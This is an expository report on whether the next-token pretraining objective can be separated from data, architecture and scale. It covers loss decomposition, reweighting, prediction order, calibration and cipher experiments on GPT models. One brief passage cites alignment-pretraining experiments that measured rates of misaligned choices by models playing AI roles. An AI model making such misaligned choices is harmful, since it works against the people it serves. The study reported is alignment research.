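# Whether the pretraining objective can be separated from data, architecture and scale

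## Pretraining and the question about its objective

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. A chatbot writes its replies by choosing from those probabilities one small piece at a time. Developers build large language models in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the network learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In the second, called post-training, developers train the same network further on far less material, which they pick or write so that the model will answer questions and follow instructions.

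Researchers have found many regularities across language models, such as mistakes that many models make and internal structures that appear in networks of quite different design. They often attribute a regularity either to the pretraining objective, which is to predict the next piece of text, or to how one developer trained one model. Most large language models share this objective, so a regularity that comes from it should persist when designs change, whereas one that comes from a single developer's choices could disappear within a year. But the objective only has an effect when a network is trained on text, and researchers disagree on whether anyone can separate its contribution from those of the text and the network.

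### How pretraining works

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens, the units that the network takes in and predicts. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a long number is split into several. The tokenizer of Llama 3, a model family from Meta, makes every whole number from 0 to 999 a single token, according to *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models represent numbers. The network therefore receives 742 as one symbol that doesn't show that the number ends in a 2.

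A network training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" (with each word treated as one token, for simplicity) receives the first four words and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss function turns the probability of the actual next word, "Mary", into a penalty, which is small when that probability is high and grows without limit as it approaches zero. The same happens at the other positions, so the network must predict "Lee" from the first five words and "Pfeiffer" from the first six. Software then computes how the penalty would change if each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) moved slightly. The optimizer uses these slopes to shift all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the penalty. The process repeats with new batches of text, for billions or trillions of tokens. This sentence never trains the network to produce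 "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

The literature uses "the objective" for both the loss function and the population loss, but only the population loss depends on what people have written. The loss function is a rule for scoring a probability, and it would score predictions of chess moves or musical notes just as well. The population loss, which training tries to lower, is the loss function averaged over a data distribution, meaning the source of the training text and how often each kind of passage appears in it.

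Developers make several more choices before training can start. The architecture determines which computations the network performs and how information passes between positions in the text. Most current language models use the Transformer, whose "attention" layers let each position draw on the positions before it. Scale covers the number of weights, the amount of text and the computing power used for the run. The recipe is everything a developer chooses for one run besides the loss function, namely the data, tokenizer, architecture, optimizer, scale and later training.

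*OpenLanguageModel* (2026) presents a toolkit for teaching and research that combines these parts in a short script. The user chooses a tokenizer, opens a stream of web text, builds a model and passes them all to a trainer. One line of the model's definition sets the kind of attention, and the user can change it without changing the data pipeline, the optimizer or the rest of the network.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the quantities involved. It describes networks with 6.9 billion weights each, trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on another 50 billion in a stage called midtraining. Midtraining used better and longer documents and raised the length of text a network could take in at once from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. These models are small by current standards;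 Fu and colleagues examined some with up to 671 billion weights.

Post-training is short compared with pretraining. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of answers with the better one labelled. For the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining and 45 billion of post-training, so pretraining used about 130 times as many tokens as post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' account, lists separate data and a separate method for each sub-stage, so the model did not learn from a single body of text.

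McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) cited this imbalance as their reason for analysing only next-word prediction in *Embers of Autoregression*, a study of how the training task shapes language models. They conjectured that the longer phase does more to shape a model's basic nature. That is plausible, but token counts don't measure how much each phase influences a model, and a few billion tokens of conversation can substantially change how it behaves.

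### The distinction, and the trouble with it

In this report, a finding is any regularity that researchers observe in trained models. An ingredient of training is a root of a finding if changing that ingredient, while holding the rest fixed, would change or remove the finding. The distinction under examination is between findings rooted in the objective and findings rooted in one training recipe.

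Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as people intend, have a practical reason to separate the objective from data, architecture and scale. They can experiment only on models that exist, and many of them expect the most dangerous systems to come later and to be built differently. Model designs change quickly. A Llama-style network has the same basic structure as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but *OpenLanguageModel* lists new components for its normalization, attention, handling of word position and feed-forward layers. The developers of both models still pretrained them to predict the next token. So if a researcher can show that a failure follows from next-token prediction, the next generation of models will probably have it too, and a remedy seems worth years of work. The same effort may be wasted on a failure that comes from one tokenizer.

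This reasoning holds only if the finding follows from next-token prediction and developers keep using next-token prediction. The second condition is a forecast about the industry, so no experiment on a present-day model can establish it.

Researchers were already sorting findings in this way in 2023. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the reversal curse, a well-known failure of recall, partially to training objectives, and takes this as a reason for more study of how developers train language models. The word "partially" implies that other factors contribute, but it doesn't indicate how to measure the objective's share.

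The pretraining objective is hard to separate from the data because "predict the next token" is not enough to predict what a model will do without knowing which text it was trained on. A network trained on records of chess games will output chess moves, while the same network trained with the same objective on a file that repeats one word a billion times will output that word. Someone who knew only the loss function could not say whether the model would speak French, do arithmetic or invent facts about minor celebrities.

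McCoy and colleagues distinguish the training task, the training distribution and the architecture, but they describe the problem that language models learn to solve as "next-word prediction over Internet text", which includes the data as well as the task. One of their examples shows how much the data matters. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, decoded messages with a shift of thirteen much better than messages with a shift of two, although the two are equally difficult. People on internet forums use the shift of thirteen to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common online. If they had settled on a shift of two, the same reasoning from next-word prediction would presumably have led to the opposite forecast. The general pattern, in which models do better on common tasks, may come from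 the objective, but which tasks are easy for a model depends on what people post online.

Text without a training rule is just as uninformative. We can't infer anything about a model from a library on a hard disk until someone decides what a network should predict from what. Every finding about a pretrained model depends on both the loss function and the data, so the fact that both are necessary doesn't help us sort the findings. By definition, an ingredient is a root of a finding only if some change to it would make a difference to that finding in particular. Researchers can test this, at least in principle, by training on the same text with a different rule or on different text with the same rule.

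### Four views and five test findings

Researchers have taken four broad positions. The first, held by McCoy and colleagues, is that the training objective explains much of how models behave, including their odd failures on tasks that look nothing like predicting text. The second, which Rohin Shah put forward in an issue of his Alignment Newsletter (Shah (2021), in *[AN #156]: the Scaling Hypothesis*), is that the data matter more than the other factors and the choice of objective is relatively unimportant. The third is that any explanation must include the learner's inductive biases, its tendencies to pick some solutions over others that fit the text equally well. *Position* (2024), a paper on the theory of language models, argues for this view because models with near-optimal loss can still differ in how they handle unfamiliar input. The fourth is that the contributions cannot be apportioned,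 because each factor's effect depends on the others.

We cannot decide between these by general argument. The following five findings make good test cases because researchers have varied at least some of the ingredients behind them and the findings are of very different kinds.

- **Reversed facts.** A model that has learned a fact in one order often fails to recall it in the other: in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.
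- **Probable answers.** Models are more accurate when the right answer is probable text: GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the hidden message was a likely sentence and in 13% when it was an unlikely one, as McCoy and colleagues report.
- **Rare facts.** Models make confident errors about facts that seldom appear in their training text: Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model three times for the first author's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates.
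- **Periodic numbers.** Models represent numbers with features that repeat at regular intervals, chiefly every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, as Fu and colleagues describe.
- **Documents about AI.** Text about AI systems changes how a model acts when it plays the part of one: adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI to the training text cut the rate of misaligned choices in written scenarios from 45% to 9% in the experiments of Tice and colleagues.

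Some of the older findings on this list have held up better than others. The failure on reversed facts is still easy to produce. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, measured accuracy near zero on reversed facts after ordinary next-token training. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of whether models invent details about concepts that do not exist, treats it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in the pretraining data. The figures on probable answers are more dated. They come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and McCoy and colleagues cautioned that the results might differ even for other versions of those two models.

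The findings also have different proposed causes. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the reversal failure comes from the current practice of training models to predict text from left to right. Kalai and colleagues derive errors about rare facts from any attempt to match the distribution of language, and they state that their analysis does not rely on next-word prediction or on the Transformer. If they are right, these errors would persist in models that match the distribution without next-token prediction, and calling them a product of "the objective" would make them seem easier to eliminate than they are.

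For numbers, the answer depends on which property one measures. Fu and colleagues found the regular intervals even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved. A stricter property appeared only with suitable combinations of data, architecture and optimizer. It requires that a simple classifier can read a number's remainder after division by 10 from the model's representation. The claim that models represent numbers periodically therefore covers two findings, which may have different causes.

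Tice and colleagues come closest to isolating a single factor. They varied only the AI-related content and kept the training method the same. In the case that lowered the rate to 9%, the added documents made up about 1% of the text. The data was therefore a cause of the result, but it may not be the only one, because we can't tell from these runs whether the same documents would have had the same effect under a different loss function.

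## What the loss function settles without the data, and what it does not

To see what the loss function contributes by itself, we can write out the population loss and look for the part that stays the same for any text. The runs of Tice and colleagues cannot isolate this contribution.

### The loss as entropy plus divergence

Write $x$ for a text, $x_t$ for its token at position $t$, and $q$ for the model. The model gives a probability to the whole text by multiplying its successive predictions:

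$$q(x) = q(x_1)\,q(x_2 \mid x_1)\,q(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\cdots$$

The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token given probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token given probability 1/100 has a loss of 4.6 nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). The probability of a whole text, $q(x)$, is the product of its token probabilities, so the token losses add up to $-\ln q(x)$.

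Now let $p$ be the data distribution, so that $p(x)$ is the probability that the source produces the text $x$. The population loss is the average charge:

$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\ln p(x)$ inside the sum splits it into two terms:

$$L(q) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

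The entropy is the loss that would remain if a model's predictions matched the source's true probabilities. It doesn't depend on $q$, so training cannot lower it. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a paper on sprays of particles in colliders, calls it the irreducible loss.

The other term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution to the model. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) explains it as the average number of extra bits needed to send texts from $p$ with a code designed for $q$. It is never negative. Since $\ln u \le u - 1$ for every positive $u$,

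$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x \big(q(x) - p(x)\big) \;\le\; 0,$$

where the sums run over the texts that the source can produce. Equality holds only when $q(x) = p(x)$ for all of them. The divergence for a whole text is also the sum of the expected divergences at each position, a rule that *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses in its proofs. A model therefore reaches zero only if its prediction is right after every opening that occurs in the source.

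The loss function alone sets the goal of matching the source, and the source determines everything else. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states as a proposition that a model minimizes the loss if and only if it minimizes its divergence from the source. Real networks don't reach zero divergence, and *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) splits what remains into the divergence that the best network of the given class would still have and the part that optimization failed to remove. Architecture and optimizer affect the result through these two parts.

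### Two corpora with the same lowest loss

A toy language has two letters, A and B. In corpus 1, each letter differs from the one before it with probability 0.9, so a typical stretch reads ABABAABABA. In corpus 2, the probability of a change is 0.1, and a typical stretch reads AAAAAAABBB. A and B are equally common in both corpora.

Leaving aside the first letter of each text, the lowest reachable loss is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$ nats per letter in both corpora. A model that reaches it on corpus 1 gives a change 90% after every letter, and a model that reaches it on corpus 2 gives a change 10%. If we score either model on the other corpus, its favourite is wrong nine times out of ten:

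| Loss in nats per letter | On corpus 1 | On corpus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model fitted to corpus 1 | 0.325 | 2.083 |
| Model fitted to corpus 2 | 2.083 | 0.325 |
| Model that always answers 50:50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The 2.083 nats consist of 0.325 nats of entropy and 1.758 nats of divergence. The model fitted to the wrong corpus has three times the loss of a model that has learned nothing. Yet the final training losses alone would not distinguish the two fitted models.

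Both models assign a probability of 0.9 to the most likely next letter, and both need only the previous letter to predict it. The loss function does not explain these shared traits, because a model trained with the same loss on a third corpus, in which each letter depends on the one five places back, would not have them. Agreement between models trained on similar corpora is therefore weak evidence that the loss function produced what they share.

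Even the loss function and the data together do not determine all of a model's behaviour. Suppose the vocabulary includes a third letter, C, that neither corpus contains. The population loss drives the probability of C to zero, but it does not constrain what the model predicts after a C, because texts containing C contribute nothing to the average. *Position* tested a similar case with a Transformer trained on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Given openings that break this pattern, such as "abaa", the model still finished with equal numbers of the two letters 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. Two other models, which had extra training on helpful or misleading examples, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on these openings. The loss does not distinguish between these behaviours, so the 43.7% has to come from the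 inductive bias of the network and its training.

Almost any prompt has a nonzero probability in real text, so this clean case is rare. But *Position* also proves, for one family of simple sources, that a model's divergence from the source can be arbitrarily small while the model still lacks the source's in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

### Moving the border between loss and data

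Developers can make some documents count for more in the loss. Suppose that textbooks form 25% of a corpus and a developer doubles the loss on them. Of every 100 documents (of equal length, for simplicity), the 25 textbooks now count as 50 and the other 75 still count as 75, so textbooks carry 50/125, or 40%, of the total. In symbols:

$$0.25 \cdot 2\,L_{\text{textbooks}}(q) + 0.75\,L_{\text{rest}}(q) = 1.25\,\big[\,0.4\,L_{\text{textbooks}}(q) + 0.6\,L_{\text{rest}}(q)\,\big]$$

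The bracket is the ordinary population loss for a corpus that is 40% textbooks. Multiplying it by 1.25 does not move its minimum, so the two procedures have the same best model. It is therefore correct to describe the change as either a new loss or new data.

The two-letter language shows how the change affects predictions. Suppose a quarter of the texts follow corpus 1 and the rest follow corpus 2. The best model then assigns a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 to the second letter of a text differing from the first. Doubling the loss on the corpus 1 texts raises this probability to 0.42, and so does raising their share to 40%. By about the tenth letter, the loss weights usually make almost no difference, because the earlier letters show which corpus the text follows.

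*Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (Salmani, Worah and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers commonly give each domain, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, a single weight. That weight combines the choice of how much a domain should influence the loss with the choice of how often training should draw examples from it. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), for instance, uses its weights to define the mixture it samples sequences from.

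The equivalence has limits. No weight can add French to a corpus that contains none. The algebra also describes the best possible model, whereas a training run takes noisy steps from small batches. *Combining resampling and reweighting for faithful stochastic optimization* (2021) notes that resampling and reweighting can give the same average step but different variance. That variance can determine where training ends up. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) has a toy problem in which one group should carry 60% of the loss but supplies only 10% of the samples. Reweighting compensates by making the update from each rare sample larger. The desired solution is then stable only if the learning rate times (1 + 0.9/0.1) stays below about 4. At a learning rate of 0.5 the product is 5, and training can jump to a worse solution, whereas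 resampling stayed near the desired one.

The gap appears in language models too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general-knowledge text for each token of mathematics. Doubling the loss on the mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27. By the algebra above, this run has the same ideal solution as a plain 7:2 mixture. But when Li and colleagues varied the loss weights in one series of runs and the data mixture in another, the scores followed different curves. Most of their figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but the 11-point gain on GSM8K is probably not noise.

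To sort findings, we need a convention for whether such weights belong to the data or the objective. A weight on textbooks refers to textbooks, so it seems most natural to count it as part of the data distribution and to reserve "loss function" for the penalty alone. Under the opposite convention, some effects that researchers now attribute to data would count as effects of the objective, even though the experiments would be the same.

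### What the tokenizer changes

The tokenizer determines which event "predict the next token" refers to. In the two-letter language, a tokenizer could merge letters into pairs, giving the tokens AA, AB, BA and BB. After a B, the best model of corpus 1 would give AB a probability of 0.81, and the best model of corpus 2 would give BB the same probability. The lowest loss doubles to 0.650 nats per token because each token now covers two letters, but the source is unchanged and the loss per letter is still 0.325.

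In ordinary text too, splitting a document into different tokens doesn't change its probability under the source, so the lowest possible total loss stays the same, but the loss per token changes because the number of tokens does. *The NLP Engine* (2015) cites Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates for English, at most 1.3 bits per character and 5.9 bits per word, and infers that predicting words is very likely the harder task. This is true for a single prediction, but an English word with its space takes up five or six characters, so 5.9 bits per word is only about 1.0 to 1.2 bits per character.

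Comparing the losses of models with different tokenizers requires a common unit, usually the byte. A hypothetical model with a loss of 2.5 nats per token and tokens averaging 4.5 bytes (0.56 nats per byte) predicts text better than one with a loss of 2.0 nats per token and tokens averaging 3 bytes (0.67 nats per byte). Researchers have also measured effects of the tokenizer on what real networks learn. These effects do not follow from the ideal solution, which is the same distribution over texts for any tokenizer that loses no information.

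### Prediction order

The pretraining objective trains a model to predict tokens from left to right, but at the ideal solution the order makes no difference, because of the chain rule of probability. For two tokens, $p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)$ and $p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$ both equal the probability of the pair. A text of $n$ tokens has $n!$ possible orders, and the product of the conditional probabilities is the same for each.

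*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written like 3×4=12. From left to right, each factor has probability 1/9 and the answer is then certain, so 3×4=12 has probability 1/81. From right to left, the last digit is a 2 in 12 of the 81 products, and 4 of those 12 have a 1 before it. Given the answer 12, the second factor is a 4 in one case out of four, and the first factor is then certain. The product 12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4 × 1 is again 1/81, so the total uncertainty is the same in both directions, although it falls on different symbols.

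Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove this for every fixed order. They add that a fair comparison requires each text to begin with a start marker, so that the loss includes the first token the model predicts, and all models to use the same tokenizer. The result extends to models with no fixed order, such as masked diffusion models, which learn to restore randomly hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. With the standard weighting, their loss equals the next-token loss averaged over all orders, and Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, note that the lowest possible loss is again the entropy of the data.

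Any difference between these methods must therefore come from limited data, limited capacity or imperfect optimization. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained networks with 405 million weights in both directions and found that the backward loss was higher than the forward loss, by 0.76% in English and 2.65% in French. Luo and colleagues, who trained 27 models on neuroscience papers, also found a small advantage for the forward direction and a much higher loss for scrambled orders. They criticize the earlier study for retraining its tokenizer on reversed text, but that study did so only in a side check and used one tokenizer for both directions in its main comparison. Xue and colleagues found that an any-order model and a model that always used one randomly chosen order both learned more slowly than a left-to-right model with the same architecture.

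A difference between objectives that would disappear in an ideal model can still be large and lasting in real ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues also trained a network on strings that give two prime numbers and then their product. Predicting these strings forwards requires multiplication, while predicting them backwards requires factoring, which is so hard for large numbers that much of cryptography relies on it. The lowest possible loss is 17.64 nats per string in both directions, but the forward model got down to 22.2 and the backward model only to about 30. More training should eventually teach the forward model to multiply, but no feasible network is likely to close the backward model's gap for large primes. In natural language, the gap between the two directions grew with model size over the range they tested.

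### A result that holds for every data distribution

Some properties, such as calibration, follow from the loss function for any source of text. A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 40% happen 40% of the time. A calibrated predictor can still be inaccurate. For example, the model that always predicts 50:50 is perfectly calibrated on both two-letter corpora.

The logarithmic penalty and squared error are both proper losses, meaning that predicting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimizing a proper loss does not in general produce calibrated predictions, although many practitioners believe it does. The paper also works out what else is needed for calibration.

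Their counterexample is logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed S-shaped curve. Cases of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and an equal number of cases of the other class are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 to the left of the overlap, exactly 1/2 within it and 1 to the right. An S-shaped curve cannot follow these steps, so even the best fit is badly miscalibrated, although the method would be calibrated if it always predicted 1/2.

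The missing condition concerns post-processing, which means applying a fixed function to the predictor's outputs. For proper losses with a single best answer, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing lowers its expected loss. If events it rates at 70% happen 60% of the time, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 would lower the loss. The model fitted to corpus 2 is an extreme case, since replacing every probability $v$ with $1 - v$ would cut its loss on corpus 1 from 2.083 to 0.325.

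Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for predictors that are only roughly calibrated. For the logarithmic loss, let $g$ be the most that a limited class of smooth adjustments to the predictions could reduce the loss, and let $s$ be the calibration error, using a measure that small changes in the predictions cannot distort. Then $2s^2 \le g$ for every data distribution, so if such adjustments could reduce the loss by at most 0.02 nats, the calibration error is at most 0.1. The theorem covers yes-or-no predictions, such as a language model's implicit prediction of whether the next token belongs to some fixed set.

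The bound holds for all data, but whether $g$ is small depends on the network and its training. Deep networks can represent such adjustments with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect well-trained ones to have already made the easy reductions in loss. Their argument is heuristic, and it has to hold for the loss on new data. An earlier generation of image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly but were poorly calibrated. So even this very general consequence of the loss function needs a condition on the model class and the training run.

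### Three readings of "objective"

If "objective" means the loss function, some claims about it hold for every source of text. The ideal model matches the source, all prediction orders have the same optimum, and a model is close to calibrated if no smooth adjustment to its predictions would lower the loss. These claims should hold as long as developers use the same loss function, but they don't specify which facts, skills or opinions a model will learn.

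If "the objective" means the population loss, it can support claims about what a perfect predictor of a particular body of text would do. McCoy and colleagues use the word this way when they write about next-word prediction over Internet text. The population loss also shows which errors barely raise the loss. If alternating texts made up 1% of a corpus that otherwise followed corpus 2, treating every text as repetitive would raise the loss by only about 0.018 nats per letter. But a perfect predictor makes no mistakes beyond those in its source, so the population loss cannot by itself explain why a model gets a rare birthday wrong. An explanation also has to assume that the model learned from limited text or has limited capacity.

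Some writers use "objective" for the whole training problem, including the prediction order, the network, the optimizer and the schedule. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) calls the failure on reversed facts inherent in the next-token objective. "Objective" there must include at least the prediction order, since neither the penalty nor the distribution being matched favours left to right. The schedule alone can also change the results greatly. Li and colleagues trained two models on the same 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics, in opposite orders. The model trained on mathematics last scored 36.62 on GSM8K, and the one trained on it first scored 0.76.

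Only this widest reading of "the objective" covers everything that real models do, including their failures. But it includes the training recipe, so a finding attributed to the objective in this sense could stop holding after the next change of schedule, even if every developer still trained models to predict the next token.

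## The view that the training task explains how models behave

McCoy and colleagues start from the task of predicting Internet text and work out what should be easy or hard for a model trained on it. They call this the teleological approach, from the Greek word for a goal, and take it from cognitive science and biology. For example, Clark's nutcracker is a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year and digs them up months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that relies much less on buried seeds. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted the difference. The same reasoning can explain faults, as when some biologists trace human back pain to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs.

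The approach is useful mainly because it leads researchers to tests they would otherwise miss. To find out whether a model can decode a cipher, most people would encode some ordinary sentences and count the correct answers. Few of those sentences would be improbable, so the test would not reveal that the model does much worse on improbable ones.

McCoy and colleagues predict that one case will be harder than another for a language model, but they don't claim that a model is incapable of either. A better prompt that raises scores on both cases is therefore not a counterexample, as long as the gap remains.

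### Why probability affects tasks with one right answer

Decoding a cipher has a single correct result, so how common that result is in ordinary writing should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why it does. A model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output}).$$

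The first factor on the right is how well the input fits a candidate output. The second is how probable the candidate is as text, regardless of the input. If the model has learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every candidate except the correct one, so the second has no effect. But if it has learned the cipher imperfectly, several candidates keep some probability, and the model leans towards those more common in writing.

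One of McCoy and colleagues' test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", encoded in rot-13, which shifts each letter by thirteen places. The last word becomes "bjy", whereas "own" would have become "bja". Suppose, for illustration, that "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" at the end of this sentence, and that the model treats "bjy" as 100 times as likely to stand for "owl" as for "own". The odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of "own", which is the answer GPT-4 gave. If the model decoded the cipher more reliably, with a ratio of 10,000 instead of 100, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of "owl". McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's answers should look as if it computed the two factors separately, not that it does so.

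The argument also implies that the worse a model is at a task, the more its answers should lean towards common text. GPT-4's errors in decoding ciphers fit this. Its rot-13 answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the correct sentence. Its answers for rot-10, which is rare online, averaged 68.4 edits away and included the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy and a version of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Other errors need a different explanation. GPT-4 sometimes put words such as "decryption" into its answers, apparently because the instructions were about ciphers.

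McCoy and colleagues made two further predictions. Models should do better on tasks that are common in the training text, since neural networks generally improve with more examples. They should also do better on common inputs. This second effect should usually be weaker, because how common an input is matters only when the model needs something it could have learned only from that input.

### The experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

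McCoy and colleagues tested these predictions by giving the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve for any input. They took 100 probable sentences from a news site. They replaced some of the words with unlikely ones to make less probable versions, then shuffled the words in those versions to make the least probable ones. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

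| Task | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decode rot-13 | Probable sentence: 51% | Shuffled words: 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Probable result: 97% | Improbable result: 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | Probable result: 83% | Improbable result: 28% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Most common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
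| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Give a public figure's birthday | Often mentioned online: 99% | Seldom mentioned: 23% |

The sorting task used numbers as a control. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but they mention ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, scoring 82% and 80%, so its difficulty with sorting words in reverse probably does not come from a general problem with sorting backwards.

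Another explanation of such failures is that small errors accumulate. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that accuracy usually fell when simple tasks became longer without becoming harder. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without error about 61% of the time, and 200 steps about 13% of the time. But accumulated errors cannot easily explain the gap between probable and improbable sentences, because each replacement word had as many letters and tokens as the original. In counting tasks, larger numbers are usually also rarer, so McCoy and colleagues compared common numbers with rarer neighbours. Accuracy was still much higher on the common ones.

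The evidence that probability affects accuracy is therefore good, at least for these two models. It is weaker evidence about the loss function, because McCoy and colleagues changed the questions and compared the answers but did not train a model with another loss function to see whether the effect would go away.

### The reliance on Internet text

Each of these predictions uses facts about what people write online, such as the relative frequency of rot-13 and a shift of two (rot-2). OpenAI had not published its training data, so McCoy and colleagues counted how often each cipher occurs in C4, a public collection of web text.

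The counts did not always match the results. GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of one and 76% on a shift of three, both above its score on rot-13, although rot-13 is by far the most common of the three in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text contained a different mix of documents from C4, since rot-13 appears mostly in forums and the other two mostly in articles explaining ciphers. That may well be right, but it preserves the prediction by changing an assumption about the data.

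They already address the general objection by defining the problem to include the Internet text as well as the task. They never claim that next-word prediction by itself makes one cipher easier than another. That fairly answers the charge that they overlook the data.

McCoy and colleagues' specific findings can disappear while the loss function stays the same. A developer could generate practice messages for all 25 shift ciphers and add them to the pretraining text in equal numbers. By McCoy and colleagues' reasoning, the gap in accuracy between rot-13 and rot-2 should then shrink or vanish, although the model would still learn by predicting the next token. A researcher who expects the gap to last because of the objective is therefore assuming that the training text won't change.

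A more general claim still holds after this change. Whatever the training text, a model that is unsure of an answer will lean towards answers that are common in that text. This tendency depends on training the model to match a distribution of texts, but the argument from Bayes' rule doesn't assume left-to-right order, so a masked diffusion model should show it too. The advantage on common tasks depends even less on the training objective, because McCoy and colleagues derive it from how neural networks generally respond to more examples.

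### Models trained to reason

If next-word prediction shapes a model's basic nature, its effects should survive later training of a different kind. OpenAI's o1 was an early chance to check this. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train o1 to solve problems by first writing out a chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1's September 2024 preview version.

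Answer probability still had an effect. On the cipher task, o1 decoded 92% of the messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable one. On all four tasks that varied answer probability, it also tended to write more reasoning tokens before giving an improbable answer.

The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared in o1. The model scored 100% on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9% on those made from second letters. Scores this high could hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter i, o1 again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded rot-13 better than rot-12 when the hidden sentences were improbable. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 used far more reasoning tokens for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, though not for the other three.

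McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's improvement to its training for reasoning, and the remaining effects to next-word prediction, which it was probably also trained on. This is plausible, but it makes the study a rather lenient test of their approach, which could explain either a large or a small improvement. Equal accuracy on probable and improbable answers, at a level well below 100%, would have counted against the approach, but McCoy and colleagues did not find this.

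Other researchers found a similar pattern in later models. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, compared English text with nonsense words. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model but wrote out the letter substitutions when decoding, scored as follows:

| Decoding accuracy of GPT-4o | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
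| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorized the encoded forms of English words. That could explain much of the gap at a shift of three, which is common online. It is less convincing at a shift of nine, where the model would have had few encoded words to memorize. A preference for probable text therefore seems likely to play a part too.

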